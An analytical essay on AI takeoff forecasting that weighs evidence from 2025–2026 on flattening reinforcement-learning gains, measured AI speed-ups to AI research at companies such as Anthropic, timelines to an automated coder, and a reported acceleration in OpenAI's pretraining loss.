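Both relationships can hold, because the effect of a delay on takeoff depends on what caused it. A delay unrelated to AI's ability to improve itself, such as a voluntary pause in training, lets more compute accumulate and could make the later takeoff faster. A delay caused by weak RL is also evidence that further improvement is hard. The extra chips still help, but they have to offset poorer returns to research. Flattening should therefore move a forecast towards a slower takeoff on balance, though by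 less than the delay alone might suggest, because compute keeps accumulating. If the flattening comes only from slower growth in RL compute, with constant returns to each tenfold increase, it is weak evidence about r or b and gives less reason to expect a slower takeoff.

### Patel and Greenblatt on compute and human data

In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast debate *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Dwarkesh Patel and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about many of the same bottlenecks. Patel had long expected shortages of compute and of data from human experts to prevent a runaway acceleration. Greenblatt's median expectation was that once AI matched the top human experts at AI research, it would bring four or five years of progress in one year.

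Greenblatt estimated that making five years of overall progress in a single year would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress, because compute would grow little in that time. This implies that algorithms and data account for about five-eighths of normal progress, and growth in compute accounts for the rest. If some of the progress attributed to algorithms came from growth in RL compute, more than eight years' worth of algorithmic progress would be needed in that year.

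At Kwa's starting pace of 5x a year, eight years of progress would make software about 390,000 times as efficient. With Kwa's middle value for how quickly ideas get harder to find, research output would have to grow about 4,300-fold over the year just to keep the pace from falling. AI labour could grow that much on the same chips, since efficiency would grow far more, but compute for experiments could not. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore plausible only if labour and research taste can replace a lot of experimentation.

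Patel pointed out that researchers had tried to get models to reason in 2022 but succeeded only once far more compute was available. Greenblatt replied that RL on written reasoning could probably have produced interesting mathematical results even with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, if researchers had got the details right. He thought that abundant compute lets researchers succeed despite bugs and badly chosen settings, and that a large supply of skilled labour would also have sped up the work. The example partly supports both views, since the basic method may not have needed much compute, but people with good intuitions still missed it for years.

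Greenblatt also thought AI research was unusually suitable for RL. A company could have a model train many small AIs on a few chips and reward it for reaching a given loss sooner. The company could also use short additional training runs on larger models, and turn successful experiments from its own research into training tasks. Partial success is easier to see in AI research than in mathematics, and improvements to AI training usually add up. Patel doubted that such exercises would produce ideas like scaling laws, whose value takes more time and compute to demonstrate. Greenblatt considered machine learning shallower than mathematics, with less need for deep new concepts and more for good intuitions about experiments.

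He called decisions about large experiments the least verifiable part of the work, because a company gets only a few attempts at them. A company can train smaller models and accept somewhat worse results to get more attempts. He thought companies were already doing this, partly because big runs such as GPT-4.5 had disappointed. As evidence, he noted that prices had risen only from about $30 per million output tokens for GPT-4 to about $50 for Mythos. Using smaller models would reduce the compute bottleneck but would not help much with methods that work only at scale.

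Patel argued that much of the improvement in coding came from human data, supplied by an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns expert judgement into training examples and RL environments. Greenblatt guessed that removing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference. He said companies had learned which environments they wanted and now used large amounts of AI labour to build them. He also estimated that they spent 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. This is a fair reply, because an input can be hard to replace even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Greenblatt described an experiment that would give better evidence, which would compare today's training methods using very little expert data with 2024 methods using a lot of it.

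They still disagreed about how well skills learned in training would transfer to other work. Patel doubted that training on contained, checkable tasks would prepare AI to run a company or negotiate a trade deal. Greenblatt expected models to learn a general ability to pick up unfamiliar work quickly, and noted that they had improved greatly since GPT-4 even at tasks that are hard to verify. He added that AI would not need political skill to transform the world if it was good enough at research on chips, factories and robots. Patel thought afterward that Greenblatt had made a fairly good case that such a speedup was plausible.

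## Whether AI research is being automated before the gains run out

A decline in gains from RL matters less if AI is already doing much of the research when the decline begins. Forecasters therefore have to compare when the gains will fall off with when AI will speed up research enough to make up for the loss. In the earlier illustration with two kinds of compute, progress slowed after parity from 2.1 to 1.3 OOMs per year. To offset a slowdown of that size, AI would have to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Estimates of AI's present effect range from far below 1.6 times to slightly above it, partly because they measure different things.

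### Trials, surveys and lines of code

The best-controlled evidence comes from METR's experiments with open-source developers, in which METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. In early 2025, AI made them about 20% slower on average, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. For late 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% (a 1.2x speed-up) for developers from the earlier study and by 4% (1.04x) for new recruits. Neither estimate rules out a slowdown. For example, the interval for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

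METR thinks the true effect could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found speed-ups of 5% to 25% in different contexts, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The participants also used 2025 tools. For an AI company in late 2026, 1.04x is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate.

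Anthropic's own staff gave a far higher figure. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, and the geometric mean of their answers, published in April, was a fourfold increase in productivity. Todd notes that the staff's median for Claude Opus 4.6 had been 2x in February. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the fourfold estimate plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

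Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3x, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing them even though they add little value, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table. Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could look at public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

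Ryan Greenblatt prefers to measure AI's speedup by how much faster a company's staff would have to work, at everything they do, for the company to be equally happy without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates with low confidence that this speedup is about 1.55x for all technical work at Anthropic and 1.75x for research engineering. If he came to believe the 4x figure by this measure, his median forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

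Kwa (2026) tried to do without self-reports. Anthropic had disclosed that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and code output rises by a factor M, a standard economic model gives:

researcher uplift = M^β

If researchers initially spend half their time coding, producing eight times as much code makes them 2.8 times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing else. The uplift stays near 2.8x whether or not extra code can replace other research work. If it can't, researchers shift time away from coding, so they must code more than 20 times faster to produce eight times as much. If it can, they spend most of their time coding and reach that output at under five times their old speed.

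Lines of code are a poor measure of useful code, though. AI may write more lines for the same function, and it helps more with routine code than with code where mistakes have serious consequences. Adjusting for the greater help with routine code gives an uplift of 2.3x to 2.7x. Also adjusting for the extra lines, using a rough figure from METR's first experiment, lowers this to about 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x.

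| Evidence | Who it covers | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment | Open-source developers, late 2025 | Time per task | 1.04–1.2x |
| Greenblatt | Anthropic's technical staff, April 2026 | Equivalent speed-up of all their work | 1.55x |
| METR's survey | 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Value of work, self-reported | 1.4–2x |
| Kwa | Anthropic's researchers, mid-2026 | Output inferred from code | 2.5x |
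| Anthropic's poll | 130 research staff, March 2026 | Output, self-reported | 4x |

Figures between 1.5x and 2.5x seem the most believable for Anthropic in mid-2026. The experiment is the most rigorous of these sources, but it studied the wrong people using older tools. The poll's respondents are the relevant group, but people are known to answer its question badly.

### From faster coding to faster progress

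Even an accurate figure for uplift overstates how much faster AI improves. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour, and AI also improves because companies train on more compute, which faster researchers do not supply. Greenblatt's rough formula allows for both. Algorithmic research speeds up with the 0.55 power of labour speed if experiment compute stays the same, and algorithms account for about two-thirds of all progress. If AI makes labour L times faster, then:

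overall speed-up = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

| Labour speed-up | Algorithmic research | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x (Kwa) | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 4x (Anthropic's poll) | 2.1x | 1.75x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |

Eight times as much code therefore amounts to 2.8 times as much research labour, which produces 1.8 times as much algorithmic progress and 1.5 times as much progress overall. Offsetting the flattening in the illustration would take 1.6 times as much overall progress, and for that AI would have to make labour about 3.3 times as fast. That is more than Kwa's estimate but less than the staff's.

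The exponent is the weakest part of this estimate. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which means a fourfold labour speed-up would make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic appears to think that labour speed-ups affect overall progress much less. In April it estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about 40x if the poll is the baseline. Greenblatt was very sceptical, since by his formula 5.3x would be enough. If Anthropic were right, faster coding would do little to replace lost RL gains, and automation would have to extend to the rest of the research process before it could.

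### What the companies report

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR has since studied Anthropic's progress with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capability index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers, either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

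METR's figures imply that AI's own contribution is 1.7x, slightly more than the 1.6x needed to offset the flattening. If the acceleration was only 1.4x, AI's contribution falls to 1.3x, which would offset less than half of the lost gains.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic could still have been scaling up RL a year after OpenAI, because RL that starts from a small base can grow a lot without adding much to total training compute. METR also thought that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. One explanation that fits is that a catch-up in training methods started the acceleration and AI assistance then kept it going. In that case, automation would have arrived at Anthropic just before the gains from catching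 up ran out.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

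*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that naively extrapolating from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't judge how hard a bottleneck would have been to see because of Anthropic's redactions.

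By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was taking over some components of the work, but people remained involved.

At the end of November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, whereas Anthropic reserves it for AI that does this work fully autonomously. AI can give scientists valuable help without changing the trend in capabilities. Still, a safety report with stated findings is better evidence than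 a remark in an interview.

The companies may also be at different stages of automating AI research. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic was getting a larger engineering speed-up from AI than OpenAI, and OpenAI a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind. If he was right, a flattening of RL gains in 2026 would have slowed Google DeepMind before automation could compensate, but might have had almost no noticeable effect at Anthropic.

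### How long the trend has to last

The AI Futures Project's simplest model estimates when the leading company will reach AC by extrapolating coding uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x at AC. With these values, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

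If gains from RL flattened, the doubling time would lengthen. A rise to ten months would halve the pace, which is close to the largest fall in the two-input illustration. If the doubling time rises at once, AC arrives after about 42 months, in February 2030. If it rises after one year, 2.4 doublings are already complete and the remaining 1.85 take another 18 months, so AC arrives after about 30 months, in February 2029. If it rises after 18 months, AC arrives only about three months later than it would have without the slowdown.

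The result also depends on how much AI helps now:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Months to AC, doubling every 5 months | Slowing to 10 months after a year | 10 months from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 13 | 15 | 27 |
| 2x | 21 | 30 | 42 |
| 1.5x | 26 | 40 | 52 |
| 1.2x | 33 | 54 | 66 |

A flattening after one year delays AC by less than two months if the present uplift is 4x, and by 21 months if it is 1.2x. The poll and the experiment therefore also imply different answers about how much RL still matters. The uplift required for AC has a smaller effect. The full AI Futures Model uses 32x in its median case, which adds less than four months at the five-month pace.

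Kokotajlo's doubling time is based largely on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, this is a doubling every two months. Correcting for Mythos being ahead of the company's usual trend gives about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo lengthened that to five out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argued that exaggeration by staff should not affect the doubling time much unless it was getting worse. It might be getting worse, because Kwa expects people to spend more time on enjoyable but unimportant coding as uplift grows.

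Greenblatt's estimates give some independent support. He thought AI's speed-up of research engineering rose from 1.4x at the start of 2026 to 1.6x in April. At that rate, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. METR's survey gives a slower trend. Its median respondent reported 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x a year later, a doubling time of about seven months on the same measure, but expected only 2.5x by March 2027. That would be a doubling time of around 20 months, which would put AC more than seven years away. The respondents mostly work outside AI companies and may be poor forecasters of their own productivity, but they expected a sharp slowdown even though no one had asked them about RL.

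AI could speed up research enough to offset the flattening before AC arrives. If AI helps only with coding, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, the 3.3x labour speed-up requires a coding uplift of about 11x. On Kokotajlo's trend, AI reaches that uplift around the end of 2027, about five months before AC. If the doubling time is ten months from the start, AI reaches it in the spring of 2029, and progress stays below its old pace for most of the time until then.

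METR's November estimate fits badly with these numbers. If AI was already making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast in October, the same formulas imply a coding uplift of nearly 14x and put AC three months away at the five-month pace. Either Kokotajlo's 2x was far too low, or AI was helping with much more than coding, or METR credited AI with gains that came from elsewhere. The last possibility deserves a good deal of weight, because few people who study uplift had estimated anything close to 14x a few months earlier.

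### Why automation could come first

Coding is about the best-suited task for RL, because software can check the results. RL could therefore keep improving coding, the skill that automating AI research depends on most, even if its gains flatten on most other kinds of work.

Work on a fixed goal with a numerical score has the same advantage. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code for training a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that real training runs became 52 times cheaper, but the improvement between the two models is still large.

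Some complete research projects fit this description too. In April, Anthropic gave AI agents the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and the scoring, and making those choices is often a large part of the research.

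An AI does not need general competence to help with AI research. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up most of the work while people still chose the direction of research. AI would also become more helpful for a while even if models stopped improving, because companies are still learning how to use the models they have. Greenblatt attributes part of the rise in uplift in early 2026 to better tools and to people changing how they work.

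Capability gains could also come from outside RL. Greenblatt expected much of Mythos's improvement to come from better pretraining, so he expected it to feel like a larger step on the skills where RL had helped least.

### Why the gains could run out first

The work people still do is mostly harder to score. Anthropic tested research judgement on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

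So models are getting better at correcting a session that has gone wrong, but a company that let them make every decision would lose many good ones. The test also covers only single steps within an investigation, where the outcome is known within hours, and not the choice of which investigation to start. Greenblatt had seen little progress by April on tasks that are very hard to verify or conceptually tricky. In November, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

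RL has particular trouble training research judgement because feedback arrives slowly. If a large training run takes three months to show whether a choice was right, a company gets four results a year for each run it can keep going at once. By comparison, generating a million attempts at a coding problem is routine. If RL's gains flatten before models acquire good research judgement from easier tasks, more compute will not fix this quickly, and human researchers will have to find a better way to train it.

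People can also become the bottleneck in more ordinary ways. Anthropic reports that human code review began to slow its work as the amount of code grew. Automated review helps, but the company calculated that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. In an extreme case, if the half of research that isn't coding got no faster and every project still needed as much of it, even infinitely fast coding could only double output. Kwa considers such a strict limit impossible because Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, which the limit would have prevented. That conclusion assumes that researchers had good reason to write all that code.

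Of the constraints on AI research, a limited supply of compute for experiments is the one better coding is least likely to relieve. At Greenblatt's exponent, making labour 20 times faster with the same chips speeds up algorithmic research only about fivefold. Kwa puts compute growth at threefold a year, which alone would increase research input about 1.6-fold annually, so automation gets substantial help as long as companies can keep buying chips. If compute growth and the gains from RL slowed together, AI would have to make up for both, and keeping progress at its old pace would require a coding uplift well above 11x.

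## What forecasters expect to replace reinforcement learning gains

How long RL gains can continue matters to a forecast only if nothing else replaces them when they end. Automated AI research could replace them if it arrives in time. Other candidates are AI that learns on the job, a more general form of RL, and a return to fast progress in pretraining. In late 2025, forecasters had little evidence for choosing between these. By the end of 2026, they had data on pretraining, where progress had sped up sharply at OpenAI.

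### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) challenges people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years and also have high hopes for RL. By AGI, Patel means something like AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. AI companies pay for RL environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

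One of Patel's examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell). An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objects that a human worker doesn't need a custom training run to learn how one lab prepares its slides, or to learn the next small task. Jobs are full of such tasks, which change from day to day, so nobody could build a training environment for each one.

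Some people answer that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make AI learn like a person. Patel finds this very implausible, because the automated researcher would have to solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades while lacking a learning ability that children have. Patel also argues that a company expecting to automate research soon would not bother teaching its models PowerPoint. That argument is weak, because even a company that expects this could sell a model that makes good slides now and spend the revenue on chips.

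If gains from RL flattened, Patel's forecast of AGI in a decade or two would hardly change, because on Patel's view RL compute is not what holds AGI back. Patel thought companies would probably release a first version of learning on the job in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Patel expected progress to be gradual, much as models have slowly become better since GPT-3 at learning from examples in a prompt.

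### Automating research without human-like learning

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project in the same month, thought AI could do most AI research without first learning to learn like a person. He suggested that companies could train models on RL environments that are orders of magnitude more diverse, including many with tasks orders of magnitude longer. Models might need more data than a person, but learning from every deployed copy at once might make up for that. Large collections of notes, regular model updates and quickly built new environments might substitute for learning on the job. He was also unimpressed by arguments about the limits of current methods, because deep learning had overcome so many supposed limits in the previous ten years.

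A reader replying to Patel's post similarly argues that if human-like learning is still 5 to 15 years away at the normal pace of research when AI takes over coding, faster research might achieve it in one to three years. Research would have to run about five times as fast. By Greenblatt's rough formula, with the same chips, research labour would have to be about 19 times as fast, far above any estimate for 2026.

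The reader also suggested that all the copies of a model, taken together, could notice that they lack some skill, collect data and build the environments to train it. Even if they needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies gathering it at once could learn a new job sooner than a person. The reader conceded that this fails for a skill like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars. Decisions about the largest training runs have a milder version of the same problem.

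This is a good answer to the dilemma, since AI that builds its own RL tasks on demand would be close to learning on the job. But it makes the forecast depend more on RL. Kokotajlo's route requires much more RL on long tasks, and at the pace of compute growth after parity, two more orders of magnitude would take more than three years unless better methods supply part of the increase. If RL on long tasks yields less than expected, Kokotajlo's date would therefore move much more than Patel's.

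### A more general form of RL

Vladimir Nesov thought AGI would require a more general form of RL, at least until compute again increased greatly around 2029 to 2031. After seeing the best models of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, he concluded that pretraining with 2026 levels of compute would not be enough. RL had produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, even with a base model no larger than DeepSeek's, but it produced such ability only in the narrow skills that companies trained. Nesov did not expect learning on the job to close that gap by 2028, unless it meant AI applying RL to itself whenever it needed a new skill.

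One candidate replacement is RL on next-word prediction. The model reasons before predicting the next word of a text and is rewarded for predicting well. This makes any text an RL task, so nobody has to build environments by hand. The method needs far more compute per word than pretraining, so Nesov thought it might become practical only around 2028 to 2030, when it could also relieve a shortage of text. A critic replied that training a larger model improves next-word prediction more efficiently, because pretraining optimises it directly, whereas RL works through sampled words. Nesov's best evidence was that an OpenAI researcher, Łukasz Kaiser, was still discussing the idea in November 2025, which shows only that companies had not ruled it out.

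If Nesov is right, gains from RL could flatten on today's tasks and resume a few years later. A forecaster would then expect a plateau in the late 2020s instead of a permanently slower trend.

### Whether another method always follows

A more optimistic view is that a new method has so far followed each exhausted one. Reasoning models arrived around the time larger base models began to give disappointing results. Perhaps AI companies narrowly escaped a slowdown and might not be so lucky again. Or perhaps researchers neglect other promising ideas while the current one still works, and turn to them when it stops. Greenblatt's account of steady trends as the sum of many advances supports the second explanation, but the switch from pretraining to RL is only one example.

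Pretraining probably wasn't exhausted, either. One commenter on LessWrong estimated that in 2025 an extra unit of compute was about 30 times more useful after pretraining than during it, and expected this to change if RL scaled badly. In the earlier two-input formula, RL has almost the same advantage, a factor of 33, when it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, but the advantage disappears as RL compute catches up. If the commenter is right, companies should return to pretraining once RL becomes expensive, and something like that happened in 2026.

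### The pretraining acceleration of 2026

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, which is essentially pretraining loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each token, so a log-perplexity of 0.7 (using natural logarithms) corresponds to about two options.

Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, analysed the figures for METR two days later. The figures cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Two straight lines fitted to the data meet in February 2026. Before then, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 per year. Afterwards it fell by 0.156 per year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls as much in about six months as it did from 2022 to early 2026. The fit excludes an internal model that OpenAI had not released.

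Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's estimate of the factor as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Newer models may also do better on code simply because companies train them on more of it. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort early comparisons, but that change came long before the break.

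In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation from inside a leading company that pretraining still works. That conclusion seems safe, but it is harder to explain why capabilities did not speed up as well. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own capability index.

METR's tentative explanation, in a 5 December research note, is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons better over many tokens can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better. METR thinks the balance between better text prediction and better use of output tokens has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Kaplan had noted a day earlier that large-scale RL raised the ECI scores of Anthropic's models a lot while hardly changing their loss.

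Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much each source contributes. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula based on the base model's log-perplexity and the release date predicted their ECI scores well. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the open-weight frontier's 13.3 points a year. Measuring perplexity on web text instead of code made little difference, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice of test data.

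The 6.9 points include longer reasoning, better data in later training and anything else that does not lower perplexity, so RL's own contribution is smaller. Ivanov was also unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. Taken at face value, the result implies that a complete stop in RL gains would slow progress from its recent pace by about half at most.

A similar split at OpenAI would explain why ECI shows no break. Suppose OpenAI's scores rise by 15 points a year throughout, and 7.5 of those points now come from falling log-perplexity. If the same fall in log-perplexity added as many points before 2026, pretraining at its old pace contributed only about 1 point a year. The contribution from everything else must then have dropped from about 14 points a year to 7.5. Gains from RL would have slowed considerably, and faster pretraining gains would have offset the loss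 almost exactly.

However, better prediction of OpenAI's code may raise scores on ECI's benchmarks by much less, in which case RL could be contributing nearly as much as before. OpenAI could settle this by publishing scores for several of its 2026 base models with the same RL training applied to each.

### Whether pretraining is also catching up

The recent pace may be temporary for the same reason as the RL boom. gw points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw also estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another of the largest training runs, which outsiders think take three to four months. gw therefore considers a catch-up the default explanation.

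Two other facts fit this explanation. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same log-perplexity as GPT-4.5, a very large model from February 2025, so OpenAI spent part of 2026 regaining a level it had already reached. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, and its acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. The two companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token.

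If the whole steep stretch is delayed progress, the average since 2022 is a better guide to the future than either line. That average is about 0.045 a year, twice the old pace and less than a third of the new one. In the ECI illustration, a return to it would reduce pretraining's contribution from 7.5 points a year to about 2, and total progress from 15 to a little under 10, close to the 9 points a year that the two-input formula gave for the period after parity. The slowdown that people expected from RL would still come, but not until pretraining had caught up.

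Pretraining can keep improving at a faster pace only if its own inputs don't run out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's best public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's best public text collection, then trained small models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these make a 44-fold gain over six years, or nearly 1.9x a year.

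The results may not hold for frontier models, which can train on a lot of mediocre text and gain less from careful filtering. New designs also matter more for frontier models because they make very large training runs possible. But if data is the main source of gains, and text written by models is a poor substitute for new human text, pretraining progress could stall. Patel and Han had no particular reason to expect this. They also cite Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many data improvements by trial and error, which might prolong the gains.

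Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms, partly discovered by AI, could come as early as 2027. The new algorithms would then keep the pace of progress high. The next few base models would help show whether the acceleration came from catching up on a backlog of two years' research, since that backlog cannot last much beyond 2027.

### Mythos as evidence about model size

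Claude Mythos Preview is the other main case from 2026 in which something besides RL may have produced a jump. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but its price suggested that it was about five times larger than earlier models. One guess is 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2 trillion for the Opus models. It scored above trend on Anthropic's capability index but roughly on trend on Epoch AI's.

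A larger model gives a one-time gain unless the company can keep enlarging it. Training a model five times the size on the same text takes about five times the compute, or 14 months of growth if compute grows 4x a year. If the text grows in proportion, training takes 25 times the compute, or 28 months of growth. These figures are rough because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but Anthropic could hardly repeat such a step every few months.

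dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. A jump combined with a steeper slope would fit a size increase followed by faster research, perhaps because Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos. One commenter reads the model card for Claude Opus 4.7 as showing that the smaller Opus models did not speed up after Mythos, which would favour size as the cause of the jump. However, Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos's outputs, which would have raised its score, so the comparison is not clean.

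Mythos is therefore decent evidence that larger models still bring gains, and that companies had not reached the limit of this approach by 2026. It is poor evidence about the pace of gains in 2027, because the limits on total compute apply to model size as well as to RL.

### Kaplan on algorithms

In the same December article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and outside estimates of Claude models' compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it to find better algorithms.

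Kaplan can see the figures, so his statement is strong evidence against forecasts in which capabilities stall as soon as training runs stop growing. It is weaker evidence about RL, because growth in RL compute can be mistaken for better algorithms. For example, a company that raised RL's share of a fixed 10²⁶ FLOP budget from 1% to 50% would use more RL compute without changing the total. Kaplan's remark that RL raised capabilities at nearly constant loss suggests that RL accounts for some of what he calls algorithmic progress.

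Some algorithmic gains also appear only when training runs grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. At the 10²⁵ FLOP used for the company's 2025 model, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson expects this overestimate to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute grows little in that time.

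Forecasts that treated RL as the only remaining source of fast gains look weaker after 2026. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected progress to slow as RL reached parity. His argument about RL was sound, but it left too little room for pretraining to recover. The correction should be larger for the next year or two than for 2030, because the gains from increasing model size and from a backlog of research both run out.

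### Tasks that software cannot check

A replacement for RL might keep benchmark scores rising without improving the skills that RL trains badly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they think how soon its effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

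Under their view, a plateau in RL gains would delay transformative AI less than most forecasting models imply, because capability is not the main constraint. It could still delay the Automated Coder, since coding is a kind of work that can be checked.

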